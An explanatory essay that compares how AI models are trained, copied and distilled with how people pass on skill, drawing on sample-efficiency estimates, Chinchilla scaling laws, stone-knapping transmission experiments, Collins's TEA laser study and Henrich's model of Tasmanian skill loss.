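# Copying, merging and distilling AI models compared with how humans pass on skill

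## Learning a skill and passing it on

Skills are hard for people both to learn and to pass on. A surgeon trains for years, and the next surgeon has to train for years too, because nobody can copy the contents of one brain into another. Developers of current AI systems use vast amounts of data and computing power to train a capable model, but the finished model is a file of numbers that anyone who has it can easily copy. Engineers can also merge the files of related models or train one model on another's output.

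When a skill takes a lot of training to learn but almost no effort to copy, the amount of training may matter little, because a developer can train one model and reuse the result many times. But copying only spreads what some model has already learned, and a learner that needs a huge number of examples for each new skill will get stuck wherever examples are scarce. Which consideration matters more depends partly on how much worse than people machines are at learning, which is hard to determine.

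### What training does

The models discussed here are mostly large language models, programs that write text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Each is built around a neural network, a very long chain of multiplications and additions. The numbers the network multiplies by are called weights, or parameters, and the largest models have trillions of them. The weights start out random, and training adjusts them so that they hold what the model has learned.

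The network takes in text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and returns a probability for each token that might come next. During training, a program computes the loss, a number that is large when the network gave a low probability to the token that actually followed. The program then computes the gradient, which gives the direction and size of the change to each weight that would reduce the loss on that text. It shifts all the weights a small step in that direction and repeats the process with the next batch of text until the text or the budget runs out.

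Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text drawn from much of the public internet, along with books and computer code. Developers then make more specialised versions of the resulting base model by fine-tuning it, or training it further on a narrower task or body of data. Much of the later training is now reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times, a checker scores the attempts, and the training program adjusts the weights to make successful attempts more likely.

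In-context learning works differently because it doesn't change the weights. If a user pastes the manual of an unfamiliar software tool into a conversation, a good model can often use the tool correctly in its next reply. A new conversation starts without the manual, so the model no longer has the skill.

Sample efficiency is how little data or practice a learner needs to reach a given level of skill. The definition doesn't specify what the learner knew beforehand. That prior knowledge is the source of most of the disagreement between people who think machines learn badly and people who think the comparison with humans is unfair.

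### How large the gap is

In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) compares how much language people and AI models learn from. A person who hears and sees about 2,000 words an hour will have encountered some 200 million by adulthood, a generous figure that assumes roughly fifteen hours a day for eighteen years. Developers train frontier models, the most capable of the day, on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. Patel calls the difference "close to a million fold", but it is 50,000-fold at ten trillion tokens and 500,000-fold at 100 trillion, so his phrase fits only the top of his range. The leading companies mostly don't publish their token counts, so outsiders can do little better than estimate a range.

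The Princeton cognitive scientist Thomas Griffiths (2020), in *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations*, had made a similar calculation for GPT-3, OpenAI's language model released that year. Someone speaking its 400 billion tokens aloud at 150 words a minute, without a break, would need more than 5,000 years. At the same pace, 100 trillion tokens would take well over a million years.

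Few researchers deny that there is a gap. In *More learning, less data*, the machine-learning researcher Albert Gu writes that the field has known about it for a while but has ignored it because scaling worked so well. Researchers disagree about whether the two numbers measure the same thing.

The most natural objection to comparing how much practice people and neural networks need is that people start with prior learning. A teenager can learn to drive with about 20 hours of practice, but only after sixteen years of learning how objects move, what roads are for and what a distracted pedestrian is likely to do. A network that starts from random weights has to learn all of that from its training data. It would be fairer to compare the teenager with a pretrained model, and some of the largest gaps in practice shrink when we do. For example, a strong language model shown one example of a new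 notation will often continue using it.

Even counting the teenager's first sixteen years, Patel estimates that a person learns to drive with at least three to four orders of magnitude (a thousand to ten thousand times) less data than Waymo and Tesla have needed for their self-driving cars. After pretraining, by his account, a model needs at least hundreds of human experts to write sample answers and scoring guides for each skill, whereas an educated person can pick up another programming language without a hundred professors. A student might do a textbook problem once or twice, but one common form of reinforcement learning has the model attempt each task hundreds to thousands of times. The evidence from after pretraining is the stronger part of his argument, because the model still needs all this practice despite having read more than any person alive. However, he does not separate the data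 a model needs to do a task at all from the data a company buys to make it dependable enough to sell, and some of the experts' work surely serves the second purpose.

Another objection is that children take in far more than words. Patel himself estimates that sight, sound and the other senses would bring the total by adulthood to tens to hundreds of billions of tokens. The gap with 10 to 100 trillion tokens is then 100 to 10,000 times, far less than a million. The signal from the eyes alone may exceed the largest text collections when measured in raw bits.

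His answer is that people who lack a sense are no less intelligent. Someone who grows up blind or deaf may be less familiar with whatever depends on that sense, but has the same general intelligence as everyone else. Deaf people who communicate only by signing and reading also take in far fewer than 200 million words. People who are both deaf and blind are a stronger example, since they lack most of the sensory stream. The argument seems right about the volume of data, because if people can lack most of the bits and still be as intelligent, the bits did not produce the intelligence. But it does not show that a body contributes nothing. A deafblind child still has touch, movement and other people who respond to what the child does, while a language model in pretraining has none of these.

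Griffiths suggests that one can view evolution as the equivalent of pretraining on a larger body of data, so that a human lifetime resembles fine-tuning. Patel objects that the genome is too small to store the result. The human genome is about three gigabytes, of which one or two per cent codes for proteins, while the weights of a frontier model take up terabytes.

How much this objection rules out depends on what one thinks evolution passed down. Griffiths describes a machine counterpart to evolution called metalearning, or learning to learn. An inner loop trains a network on one task from little data, and an outer loop measures how well that worked across many tasks and adjusts the learner accordingly. In a popular version, Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning, the outer loop adjusts the starting weights so that a single gradient step on a new task already gives a good result. The genome is too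 small to pass on starting weights on anything like the scale of a frontier model's. But it is large enough to specify a learning procedure, and Patel accepts that evolution probably found the right hyperparameters (the settings that govern how a network learns) and loss functions (what counts as an error), while the learning itself still happens within a lifetime.

Both sides agree that evolution helps humans learn, but they disagree about how. One view is that evolution mainly supplied knowledge, so a model's training on trillions of tokens is largely catching up, which needs to happen only once. The other is that evolution supplied a better way of learning, which machines lack and won't gain from more text. The genome's small size favours the second view, though a compact set of innate expectations about objects, faces or speech could replace a great deal of data.

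### Whether larger models would close it

Another reply is that perhaps people learn from little data because their brains are such large networks, and machines will do the same once they grow. The brain has about 100 trillion synapses, the connections between nerve cells. Patel estimates that a frontier model has about 5 trillion weights. If a synapse is roughly equivalent to one weight, which is a guess, the brain is some twenty times larger. Larger models need less data to reach a given loss.

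One can check this against the scaling laws, formulas that researchers fit to many small training runs in order to forecast large ones. The best known comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained over 400 language models, with 70 million to 16 billion weights and on 5 to 500 billion tokens, and fitted the final loss L to the number of weights N and the number of training tokens D:

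L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the lowest loss any model can reach, because language is partly unpredictable. A/N^α is the extra loss from having too small a model, and B/D^β is the extra loss from having too little data. The fitted exponents were about 0.34 for α and 0.28 for β. To test the conclusions, the team trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla, after which the scaling law is named, outperformed Gopher, a model four times larger that was trained with the same amount of computing.

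Patel uses the law to work out how much data a developer could save by making the model arbitrarily large. The calculation is short enough to follow by hand.

The computing power needed for training is proportional to N times D, so a developer on a fixed budget has to trade one against the other. The split is best when a one per cent increase in either would lower the loss by the same amount. One per cent more weights lowers the size penalty by α per cent, and one per cent more data lowers the data penalty by β per cent. At the best split, α × (size penalty) = β × (data penalty), so the size penalty is 0.28/0.34, or about 0.82, times the data penalty.

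If N grows without limit, the size penalty vanishes, and the data penalty can rise to 1.82 times its old value without changing the total loss. Since the data penalty is proportional to 1/D^0.28, the data can shrink by a factor of 1.82^(1/0.28), or about 8.5, which Patel rounds to ten. The constants A and B cancel, so the answer is the same at any scale. A model only twenty times larger, the size of the brain on the assumption above, would need about 4.5 times less data. The gap to explain was a factor of at least 50,000, or at least 100 on the most generous count of sensory input.

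The calculation assumes a model with the best split between size and data, which many models do not have. Hoffmann and colleagues' results led to a rule of thumb of about 20 tokens per weight, but as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains, that ratio is optimal only for training compute. Developers now deliberately train many small models on far more data, because a small model takes less compute to run. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) gives a figure of about 2,000 tokens per weight for this practice. For such a model the possible saving is much larger, around 180 times by the same method with the corrected exponents given below. Most of that saving only recovers the extra data that the developer chose to use in order to keep the model small. Patel's frontier figures, 5 trillion weights and up to hundreds of trillions of tokens, are much closer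 to the rule of thumb.

Researchers have rechecked the formula repeatedly since 2022. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) at the research organisation Epoch AI reconstructed 240 of the original data points from the colours in a published chart and refitted the law. They found that the original team's fitting program had stopped too early and that rounding in the published exponents added to the error. With their corrected exponents, 0.348 and 0.366, the saving from unlimited size is a factor of about 7. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) deliberately introduced errors into the model sizes used in the analysis and found that the main results held even when the errors were sizeable.

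Others object to the shape of the formula. Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, report that it often fits markedly worse than other methods and has no strong theoretical basis. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, found that it fails in the situation Patel imagines, where data is fixed and computing power is plentiful. Because the formula adds the two penalties, the penalty for having less data should be the same for small and large models. In their runs, on 100 to 400 million tokens, that penalty grew with model size. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, saw a related pattern when they trained models repeatedly on the same text. Larger models overfitted faster, memorising their training text at the expense of predicting new text.

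Given these findings, 8.5 is a rough figure, and extrapolating to unlimited size is doubtful. The findings also don't support the idea that size alone is enough, because a shortage of data harms huge networks most.

Repeating the same data helps a model learn more from it, and better training methods help more. *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026) summarises an earlier study in which going over the same data up to about four times was nearly as good as having fresh data, with useful gains until about the sixteenth pass. Kim and colleagues came closest to training a model under human conditions. They limited themselves to 200 million tokens of web text, which happens to match Patel's count for a lifetime, but used as much computing power as they wanted. With ordinary methods, more passes and more weights eventually made the models worse. With weight decay (a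 steady pull of the weights towards zero, which discourages memorising) at up to thirty times the usual strength, larger models kept improving. Averaging the predictions of several separately trained models helped further. Together these steps improved results about as much as having five times the data. In a separate test on mathematical text, training on 4 billion tokens with their methods gave better results than training on 73 billion without them.

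A good year's work on sample efficiency gave factors of 5 and 17. Those are large gains for a neglected problem, but still far short of the thousands. The experiments were small (most models had under 1.5 billion weights), and no one knows whether such gains multiply as researchers find more of them.

A deeper problem with using these laws to compare machines and people is that they describe loss rather than skill. A person who has encountered 200 million words would do badly at assigning exact probabilities to the next token of a random web page, and so would never reach the loss that the calculation holds fixed. Skill also doesn't rise smoothly as loss falls, and a modest improvement in prediction might make a model much quicker at picking up new tasks in context. Patel's check supports the claim that, under the laws researchers have fitted so far, making the present kind of network bigger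 would not let it reach its current predictive accuracy from anything like a human amount of text. That is narrower than his conclusion that humans are "on a different scaling curve altogether".

### Why people had to learn quickly

Griffiths argues that people learn from so little because they have no choice. He sees human intelligence as a solution to problems shaped by limits on time, computation and communication.

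Humans can only learn from the data they have time to gather. Even a whole life devoted to learning offers well under a million hours of experience, and someone who needed thousands of examples to recognise a tiger would have been killed before seeing them all. With the data fixed, the only way to learn more is to start with good inductive biases, Griffiths's term for everything other than the data that shapes what a learner concludes. AI engineers could usually get more data instead, which was easier and worked better than trying to design good biases.

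Human computation is limited because each person has one brain of fixed capacity, so people break problems into parts and reuse the pieces. Griffiths's example is the Rubik's cube. Computers have established that no position is more than 20 moves from the solution, and a very large lookup table holds the shortest paths. The fastest human solvers take around 50 moves, using methods that fit in a short booklet.

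The limit on communication makes the limits on time and computation more severe. Griffiths points out that if people could transfer what they had learned directly to one another, being eaten by a tiger might not be so bad, because the learning would survive, and many brains could work on a hard problem at once. Brains cannot transfer learning this way, and he treats language, teaching and institutions as ways of working around that. Machines need not share this limit, because engineers can copy what one system learns straight to another, or train a single system on experience that many have gathered in parallel.

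On this account, people's ability to learn from little experience is linked to their difficulty in sharing it. A species that could pool its experience directly would have had less need to learn so well from each piece of it. The argument explains why people should be sample-efficient but not how they manage it, so it does not settle whether machines could both learn from little experience and share it directly. Griffiths does not claim that they cannot. He thinks machines will come to resemble people in this respect where they face the same constraints.

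AI builders may be starting to run short of data. In 2020 Griffiths could treat the amount of data as mostly a question of the builder's budget. Kim and colleagues estimate that web text grows by about 3 per cent a year while the computing power used for pretraining grows fourfold, and at those rates text will run short. Griffiths had already named fields where no budget would help much, such as particle physics and cosmology, where few data exist. He also mentions software that has to adapt to each new user, who may give up on it if it learns too slowly. What the software's other copies have learned may not help much, because they learned it from other people.

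## How people pass on skill

Someone learning a skill from another person has to learn it by watching, listening and trying. Stone-tool making is useful for comparing these ways of learning because it is hard to master but simple enough to study in a laboratory. People and their extinct relatives have also been doing it for about 2.5 million years.

To make a basic tool, a knapper strikes a lump of flint (the core) with a hammerstone so that a thin, sharp flake breaks off. The blow has to land close to the edge of the struck surface (the platform), and the angle between the platform and the side of the core has to be right. Otherwise the flint breaks into useless pieces or doesn't break at all.

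### Imitation, teaching and apprenticeship

A novice who watches someone make stone tools can copy two different things. In *Experimental evidence for the co-evolution of hominin tool-making teaching and language*, Morgan, Uomini and colleagues (2015) use "imitation" for reproducing the toolmaker's movements, such as the grip and the swing of the arm, and "emulation" for reproducing what the toolmaker does to the objects, such as bringing the stone down near the edge, with whatever movements the learner likes. The toolmaker doesn't have to notice the novice watching in either case.

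Teaching starts when the knapper does something for the learner's benefit, such as slowing the blow down, turning the core so the learner can see it, moving the learner's fingers, pointing to the right spot or explaining the angle. Griffiths points out that a learner who will see only a few examples should see the best ones.

An apprenticeship combines teaching with long practice. In the brain-imaging study *Cognitive Demands of Lower Paleolithic Toolmaking*, six Exeter archaeology students learned knapping through instruction, coaching and demonstration, and also practised alone and kept a log. Traditional knapping apprenticeships last several years, according to anthropological work that Morgan and colleagues cite, and precise control over how the stone breaks can take decades. *The co-evolution of hominins and Stone Age culture*, a review, describes brain scans that showed structural changes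 during tool-making training in areas connecting the parietal and frontal cortex. These changes loosely correspond to the adjusted weights of a trained model.

When people pass on skills over many generations, they build up cumulative culture. *Early knapping techniques do not necessitate cultural transmission* (Snyder, Reeves and Tennie, 2022) defines this as know-how that people pass on intact, and can therefore add to, until no single person could reinvent it. Archaeologists disagree about when stone tools reached that point, but nobody thinks one person starting from nothing could build a gas laser.

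### Tacit knowledge and the TEA laser

Michael Polanyi, a physical chemist who became a philosopher, introduced the idea of tacit knowledge, which is skill that people can use but cannot fully put into words. In *The Tacit Dimension* (1966), he wrote that "we can know more than we can tell". For example, people can recognise a familiar face among thousands without being able to say how. In his earlier book *Personal Knowledge*, he gave the example of cyclists, who stay upright by steering into each fall along a curve that depends on their speed and angle of lean. Few cyclists know this rule, and learning it would not help a beginner to ride. Similarly, a knapper can judge the force of a blow without being able to explain fully how.

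The sociologist Harry Collins wanted to show that science depends on such knowledge too. In *The TEA Set* (1974), he traced how the transversely excited atmospheric pressure (TEA) laser spread from laboratory to laboratory. Gas lasers of the 1960s ran at low pressure, because at higher pressure the electric discharge that powers them tends to collapse into an arc instead of spreading evenly through the gas. A Canadian defence laboratory solved the problem by firing very short pulses across the tube, and announced the result in early 1970. The equipment cost between £500 and £2,000, and someone who had already built the simpler version could build another in a few days. It was also easy to tell whether a laboratory had acquired the skill, because its laser either worked or didn't.

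In the summer of 1971 Collins found seven British laboratories that had built the laser or were trying to. He interviewed people at all of them, and later at the five North American laboratories from which the technique had come. Nobody he spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, even counting unpublished reports. Several had tried, and there was plenty to read, with about thirteen new papers a quarter citing the original article. In a later Q&A with *Physics Today*, he recalled that people who worked only from articles ended up with something that looked like a laser but didn't work.

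The successful laboratories had all been in contact with one that had a working laser, through visits, telephone calls or an exchange of staff. In four of the twelve links that Collins traced, someone went to work at the source laboratory for a while. Two of his interviewees tried to learn from a third party who had all the details but had never built the laser, and both failed.

Some of what laboratories learned through contact was surprisingly mundane. One source laboratory gave out equations for the shape of its electrodes and gave the impression that they had to be machined very precisely. A British laboratory spent perhaps six months and £2,000 on the job and found it impossible. Another British group filed the electrodes roughly to shape using templates, an American one used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked. In another case, an experienced visitor noticed that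 whether a laser worked depended on the inductance of its transformer, which people at the time thought insignificant.

These examples complicate the study's usual lesson, that some knowledge cannot be written down. Once someone has noticed that the inductance matters, that fact can go into an article, and so can the fact that banister rail will do. The builders had left these details out because they did not know which ones mattered. One of them told Collins that he had four conflicting theories of how the device worked. Other omissions were deliberate. Laboratories that felt they were competing answered visitors' questions but volunteered nothing, and a member of the Canadian laboratory said that a published article always contained enough to prove the work had been done but never enough for others to repeat it.

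The interviews are strong evidence that written instructions leave out things a builder needs, and weaker evidence that some of those things can't be put into words. Collins supports the stronger claim with a philosophical argument. Even someone solving an equation uses rules that nobody has taught or listed, such as that x means the same in chalk as in print. Any attempt to list them all turns into a list of every use of x so far, which would not tell anyone how to use it next time. He admits that he picked a new, experimental field because it suited his thesis, and that a laboratory could always reinvent the laser without help. He also mentions an unusually thorough later article, with scale drawings and manufacturers' part numbers. One American group that set out to build from it first telephoned its authors to check the tolerances, and after the call decided to machine the electrodes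 from graphite instead of aluminium.

### How much people can tell each other

Much teaching relies on speech, and the rate at which speech conveys information can be estimated. *Different languages, similar encoding efficiency* (Coupé, Oh and colleagues, 2019) found that languages convey information at similar average rates, about 39 bits per second. A bit is the information needed to choose between two equally likely options. According to *Similar information rates across languages, despite divergent speech rates*, from the French research agency CNRS, each syllable carries between 5 and 8 bits in the 17 languages studied, so hearing one is like learning which of 32 to 256 equally likely syllables has come next. Languages with less information per syllable are spoken faster, which keeps the rates similar. At 39 bits per second, speakers of a language with 5 bits per syllable say nearly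 eight syllables a second, and speakers of one with 8 bits say about five.

*The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) later gave a still lower estimate, about 10 bits per second, for deliberate behaviour in general. Zheng and Meister drew on about a century of earlier experiments and ran no new ones, according to Caltech Magazine's *The Remarkably Slow Speed of Thought*. One of their examples is an expert typist copying a manuscript at 120 words a minute. At five characters a word, that is 10 keystrokes a second, or about 10 bits, because English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit for somebody who knows the language. If the letters were random, each would carry nearly five.

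The speech and typing figures rest on different assumptions, so they do not show that talking is four times as informative as typing. The speech figure assumes that each syllable is fairly hard to predict, while the typing figure assumes that the reader can use knowledge of English to predict the text. At the typing figure's one bit per character, speech at 150 words a minute carries about 12 bits per second, close to the typist's rate.

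At 39 bits per second, the rate of speech, reading out one terabyte of a model's weights would take about 6,500 years. But this rate is a poor guide to how long it takes to teach a skill, because bits measure how unpredictable a signal is, not how much the listener learns from it. The words "platform angle" contain very few bits, yet they can save an experienced stone knapper an afternoon and mean nothing to a beginner. A teacher doesn't have to transmit everything the pupil will end up knowing, since the pupil already has a working body and years of experience with solid objects.

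The figure for behaviour counts only what changes the outcome of the task. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) gives the example of hitting a key slightly harder, which does not alter the text and so adds nothing to the typist's rate. In knapping, the force of the blow does affect the result, so the rate depends on which differences between flakes one counts. The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei told The New York Times (2024) that he found the argument convincing for conscious tasks, but that the estimate leaves out the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk or recover from a trip, and that including them would give a vastly higher rate. Craft skill does not fit neatly into either category, because an apprentice spends years turning deliberate movements into automatic ones.

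A demonstration gives the learner far more information than speech does. Zheng and Meister estimate that people take in about 100 million times more information through their senses than they put out through behaviour. Most of this sensory information goes unused, and a novice watching a fast blow may well miss the one feature that matters. Much of a teacher's help may therefore be in showing the pupil where to look.

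### Passing a skill down a line

In a transmission chain, an experimenter trains one person, who helps a second to learn, who helps a third, and so on. Morgan and colleagues used this method with 184 students at St Andrews to test how well different kinds of social learning transmit knapping. Each student had five minutes to learn and up to twenty to make as many good flakes as possible from one core. The student then became the next one's model or tutor, except where learners saw only finished flakes. Students were paid by performance, and those allowed to teach also earned more if their pupils did well. The team ran six chains for each of five conditions, four of up to five people and two of up to ten.

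The table gives the team's estimates for the first learner in each chain, who learned from a trained experimenter.

| What the learner had to go on | Usable flakes | Share of flakes that were usable | Chance that a strike gave a usable flake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished flakes only | 16 | 55% | 3% |
| Watching the tutor | 18 | 58% | 4% |
| Tutor could slow down, turn and adjust the learner's grip | 20 | 72% | 6% |
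| Gestures as well | 22 | 72% | 7% |
| Speech as well | 25 | 73% | 10% |

Watching someone make flakes was hardly better than looking at finished ones. Nearly all the gain in the share of usable flakes came from the simplest kind of teaching, which used no gestures or words. Speech helped most in raising the chance that any one strike would succeed.

The gains were lost by the fifth person, when performance was similar in all conditions and close to what people managed with no teaching. In the chains where people could talk, tutors said less as the chain went on, and less of what they said was correct. Learners soon forgot the point about platform angle, while the simpler point about striking near the edge lasted longer and stayed more accurate.

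Morgan and colleagues acknowledge that five minutes is an unrealistically short lesson, so the chains do not show that taught skills normally vanish within five generations. They point out that in earlier chain experiments, transmitted knowledge was more stable when people had time to practise alone. They also mention an experiment in which paper plane designs improved from person to person even when transmission was very simple. They suggest that paper planes may be easy enough to make that teaching adds little. If that is right, how faithfully a skill must be passed on depends on how hard it is, and results from one task do not necessarily apply to another.

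Other researchers dispute the importance of speech. Cataldo, Migliano and Vinicius (2018), in *Speech, stone tool-making and the evolution of language*, noticed that earlier studies had always combined speech with showing. They gave 71 students five minutes with one skilled tutor, who taught by gesture alone, by speech alone, by both, or not at all. About 27 per cent of the flakes were usable in the gesture group, 30 per cent in the group with both, and 19 per cent in the speech group. The speech group did not do reliably better than the group with no instruction, where 15 per cent were usable. The students did not go on to teach others in a chain. Only 11 of them received both kinds of teaching, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit from adding words to gestures.

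Cataldo and colleagues also object that speech did not significantly beat gesture on any one of the six measures in the St Andrews results, while Morgan and colleagues claim strong evidence across all six together. Both can be right, since several small differences in the same direction can add up to good evidence. In *Teaching to make stone tools*, Lombao, Guardiola and Mosquera (2017) compared imitation, gesture and speech in 30 novices and took their results to support a link between tool-making and the origins of language. Whatever the answer about language, the result for speech alone fits what happened with the laser, in that people can describe an unfamiliar physical skill at normal talking speed and pass on almost none of it.

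Snyder and colleagues raise a more basic objection, that experiments in which teaching improves knapping don't show that teaching is necessary. They put 28 people, one at a time, in a room with a granite block, a river cobble, a painted glass hemisphere that could serve as a core, and a box with a reward inside. Cutting a rope would open the box, but nobody mentioned stone tools. In a questionnaire afterwards, 25 of the participants reported that they had never seen or tried knapping. All 25 discovered a knapping technique within the four-hour session, and 22 of them made a cutting tool and used it without any hint. The first successful fracture came after 36 minutes on average.

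This is good evidence that modern adults can reinvent simple flaking. But most of the participants had at least seen a stone tool before, so they may have known what a good result looked like. The experiment also set a low standard, because one sharp edge was enough to cut the rope, while an expert can take dozens of flakes from one core.

### Copying or rebuilding

Researchers have long disagreed about what learners do in all these cases. Robert Boyd, Peter Richerson, Joseph Henrich and Michael Tomasello, whose work dominates the study of cultural evolution, emphasise faithful copying. Tomasello compares culture to a ratchet. If each generation copies a technique accurately, an improvement lasts until somebody makes the next one; otherwise the technique slips back. Bakshi (2026), in *What General Intelligence Requires*, summarises Henrich as holding that the unit of adaptive intelligence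 is therefore a "collective brain" rather than the individual mind.

Morgan and colleagues apply this reasoning to the archaeological record. The earliest stone-tool tradition, the Oldowan, changed very little for some 700,000 years. They suggest that its makers learned mostly by watching, so innovations disappeared faster than they could spread. This is a reasonable inference from the chains, but it extrapolates from five-minute lessons for students to hundreds of thousands of years. Morgan and colleagues also acknowledge that other limits, such as the ability to plan, may have mattered as much.

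Copying every step is especially valuable when a learner cannot see why some of them matter. Henrich's example is bitter cassava, a root that releases cyanide unless the cook processes it thoroughly. Someone who dropped the steps that seemed pointless might not fall ill for years, and would probably not connect the illness with the change.

On the other view, which owes most to the anthropologist Dan Sperber, exact copying is the exception. A learner observes only some movements, some words and a finished object, and has to work out what skill would produce them. Each learner therefore rebuilds the skill from the available evidence and a good deal of prior knowledge. Traditions stay recognisable because people with similar minds and bodies, working with similar materials, tend to arrive at similar solutions. The locked-box experiment fits this account well. The knappers had no one to copy,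 yet they kept finding the same few techniques, because a person can break a piece of glass with a rock in only a limited number of ways.

The finding that solitary practice stabilises a chain also supports the idea that learners rebuild a skill rather than store a copy of it. A stored copy would have more chances to drift when the learner practised alone. Practice helps because a pupil who strikes the stone at a misremembered angle gets no flakes and tries another.

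The two accounts seem to me to describe different parts of the same skill, and an experiment on handaxes shows that novices can learn one part before the other. Putt and colleagues found that novices whose instructor talked to them reproduced the instructor's technique more accurately than novices taught without speech, but made worse flakes. They had copied the plan, but each of them still had to develop the control to carry it out.

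Rebuilding a skill is slow because words and demonstrations never fully specify a movement. The learner has to try, look at the result and adjust, and the teacher's own thousands of strikes shorten this practice only through the few hints the teacher can give. Even in the best-taught condition at St Andrews, a beginner's strike failed nine times out of ten. Every new apprentice has to repeat this practice, and a technique can disappear if no one does so for a generation.

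In return, the learner ends up with something they can repair and change. One British group told Collins that they had built what was, as far as they could see, an exact copy of a working laser. It failed, they could not explain why, and they gave up. The British defence laboratory that had learned through visits and calls developed its own distinctive and successful design, and within a few years information was going back across the Atlantic to the laboratories that had taught it.

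## How institutions lose expertise

A technique can survive one group forgetting it if other groups also know it. By the mid-1970s, for example, the TEA laser no longer depended on the Canadian laboratory that invented it. A skill that only one group has can vanish even if everyone in the group values it.

An organisation most obviously loses a skill when the people who have it die or retire before anyone has learned it from them. An organisation that hired most of its experts in the same few years is especially exposed, because they will also leave within a few years of each other. Skills can also fade while their holders are still at work. When a factory stops making a product, its workers get out of practice, managers move them to other jobs, and the factory eventually scraps the machines.

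Other losses happen while everyone follows the old procedure. A supplier may change an ingredient, or a new plant may clean its raw materials better than the old one, and the same steps then give a different result. This is hardest to fix when the change affects something nobody knew was important, like the transformer in Collins's laser story. Nobody can deliberately record or teach such a detail, so it survives only as long as conditions stay the same.

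A group can also lose skill because it has too few learners. Pupils tend to fall a little short of their teacher, and a small group is less likely to include an exceptional pupil who makes up the loss.

### Henrich's model of skill loss

Henrich (2004), in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, turned this last idea into a formula. Suppose N people are learning a skill, and z measures how good each of them is, for example how straight an arrow they can make. In each generation, everyone tries to copy the most skilled person. Most end up worse than the person they copied, but a few end up better through a lucky mistake or an experiment that works.

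Henrich assumes that the copiers' results follow a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a long tail on the high side. Its peak lies a distance α below the expert's skill, so α is large for skills that are hard to copy. The width of the curve is β, which is large when people draw very different conclusions from watching the same expert. The change in average skill from one generation to the next is then:

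Δz̄ = −α + β(0.577 + ln N)

The formula combines a loss from imperfect copying with a gain from copying the best person. The peak of the Gumbel curve lies α below the expert's skill, but the curve's long upper tail puts its average 0.577β above the peak, so the average copier falls short of the expert by α − 0.577β. In a group of N people, the expert was already ahead of the average person by about β ln N, where ln is the natural logarithm. The group improves if this lead is larger than the copying loss. The two are equal at the critical population size, N = e^(α/β − 0.577).

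For a difficult skill with α = 8 and β = 1, the critical size is about 1,670 learners. With 5,000 learners, ln N is 8.52 and average skill changes by −8 + 0.577 + 8.52, or about +1.1 per generation. With 800 learners, ln N is 6.68 and the change is about −0.7. The smaller group gets worse even though its members are just as able and some of them still surpass their teachers. For an easier skill with α = 4, the critical size is only about 31, and both groups improve.

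Henrich's formula therefore predicts that a shrinking population will lose its most difficult techniques while keeping or improving the simple ones. It also predicts that variety helps, since a larger β gives the next generation a better expert to copy. The number of learners has only a weak effect because it enters the formula as a logarithm, so ten times as many learners add only 2.3β to the change.

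In the knapping chains at St Andrews, each student learned from one person, so N = 1 and the logarithm is zero. The formula then predicts decline for any skill with α above 0.577β.

### The Tasmanian evidence

Henrich wanted to explain why the people of Tasmania had so few kinds of tool. Their ancestors walked there from Australia about 34,000 years ago, and rising seas cut the island off between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, Tasmanians had about 24 kinds of tool. Aboriginal people on the mainland, 200 kilometres to the north, had nearly all of these and hundreds more, including boomerangs, fishing nets and sewn bark canoes.

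Tasmanians had once made some of the missing tools. At a site called Rocky Cape, archaeologists found one bone tool for every three stone tools in layers about 7,000 years old, but only one for every fifteen in layers about 4,000 years old. Bone tools disappeared about 3,500 years ago. Tasmanians probably lost warm sewn clothing too, since they seem to have used some of the bone tools to make it. Over the same period their stone tools became smaller and finer, which fits the prediction that simple skills can improve while difficult ones decay.

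Henrich starts with an estimated 4,000 Tasmanians at the time of European contact. He leaves out children and older people and assumes that men and women learned different skills, which gives about 800 learners. But nobody knows α or β for any Tasmanian skill, and Henrich could only hope that experiments would one day measure them. Without those numbers, the formula shows that a fall in population could have caused the losses, but not that Tasmania's was large enough to do so.

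Fishing is the most disputed loss. Fish bones are common in Tasmanian deposits from 8,000 to 5,000 years ago and gone by 3,800 years ago, and Tasmanians refused fish when Europeans offered it. One archaeologist has argued that the old bones came from the stomachs of butchered seals, so the islanders may never have fished. Henrich answers that seal bones still appear in deposits after fish bones disappear, and that his argument would hold even if the islanders had never fished.

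A broader objection is that Tasmanians gave up tools they did not need. Some archaeologists have suggested that grease and ochre kept out the cold better than clothing, or that seals and seabirds were a better use of a hunter's time than fish. In 2006 the anthropologist Dwight Read made a similar argument, that the Tasmanian toolkit was adequate for the island and that the complexity of foragers' tools depends on how risky their food supply is and how often they move camp. Henrich replied that Read had misunderstood the model.

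Henrich's best evidence against this objection was his earlier comparison of Tasmania with Tierra del Fuego, at the tip of South America. Tierra del Fuego is colder but has a similar windy maritime climate, and its people also lived on seals, birds and shellfish. They had bows, barbed spears, nets, snares, sewn clothing and canoes with paddles. They outnumbered the Tasmanians by at least two to one and kept in contact with larger groups to the north.

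In a comparison of food-getting tools among 23 foraging peoples, the Tasmanians and the Tiwi tied for the least complex tools. The Tiwi had lived on two islands off northern Australia with little outside contact, but there were about 5,500 of them, more than the estimate for Tasmania, so their case is better evidence for the effect of isolation than of small numbers. Arctic peoples had the most complex tools, as one would expect if risk drives complexity.

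Chance could also explain the losses, since in a small group the few people who know a technique may happen not to pass it on. Henrich replies that chance should remove simple tools at least as often as complex ones. He also argues that people should reinvent a useful tool lost by accident, but the Tasmanian losses lasted for thousands of years. In his model, a clever individual can reinvent a tool many times without it lasting, because each new generation of copiers loses some of the skill.

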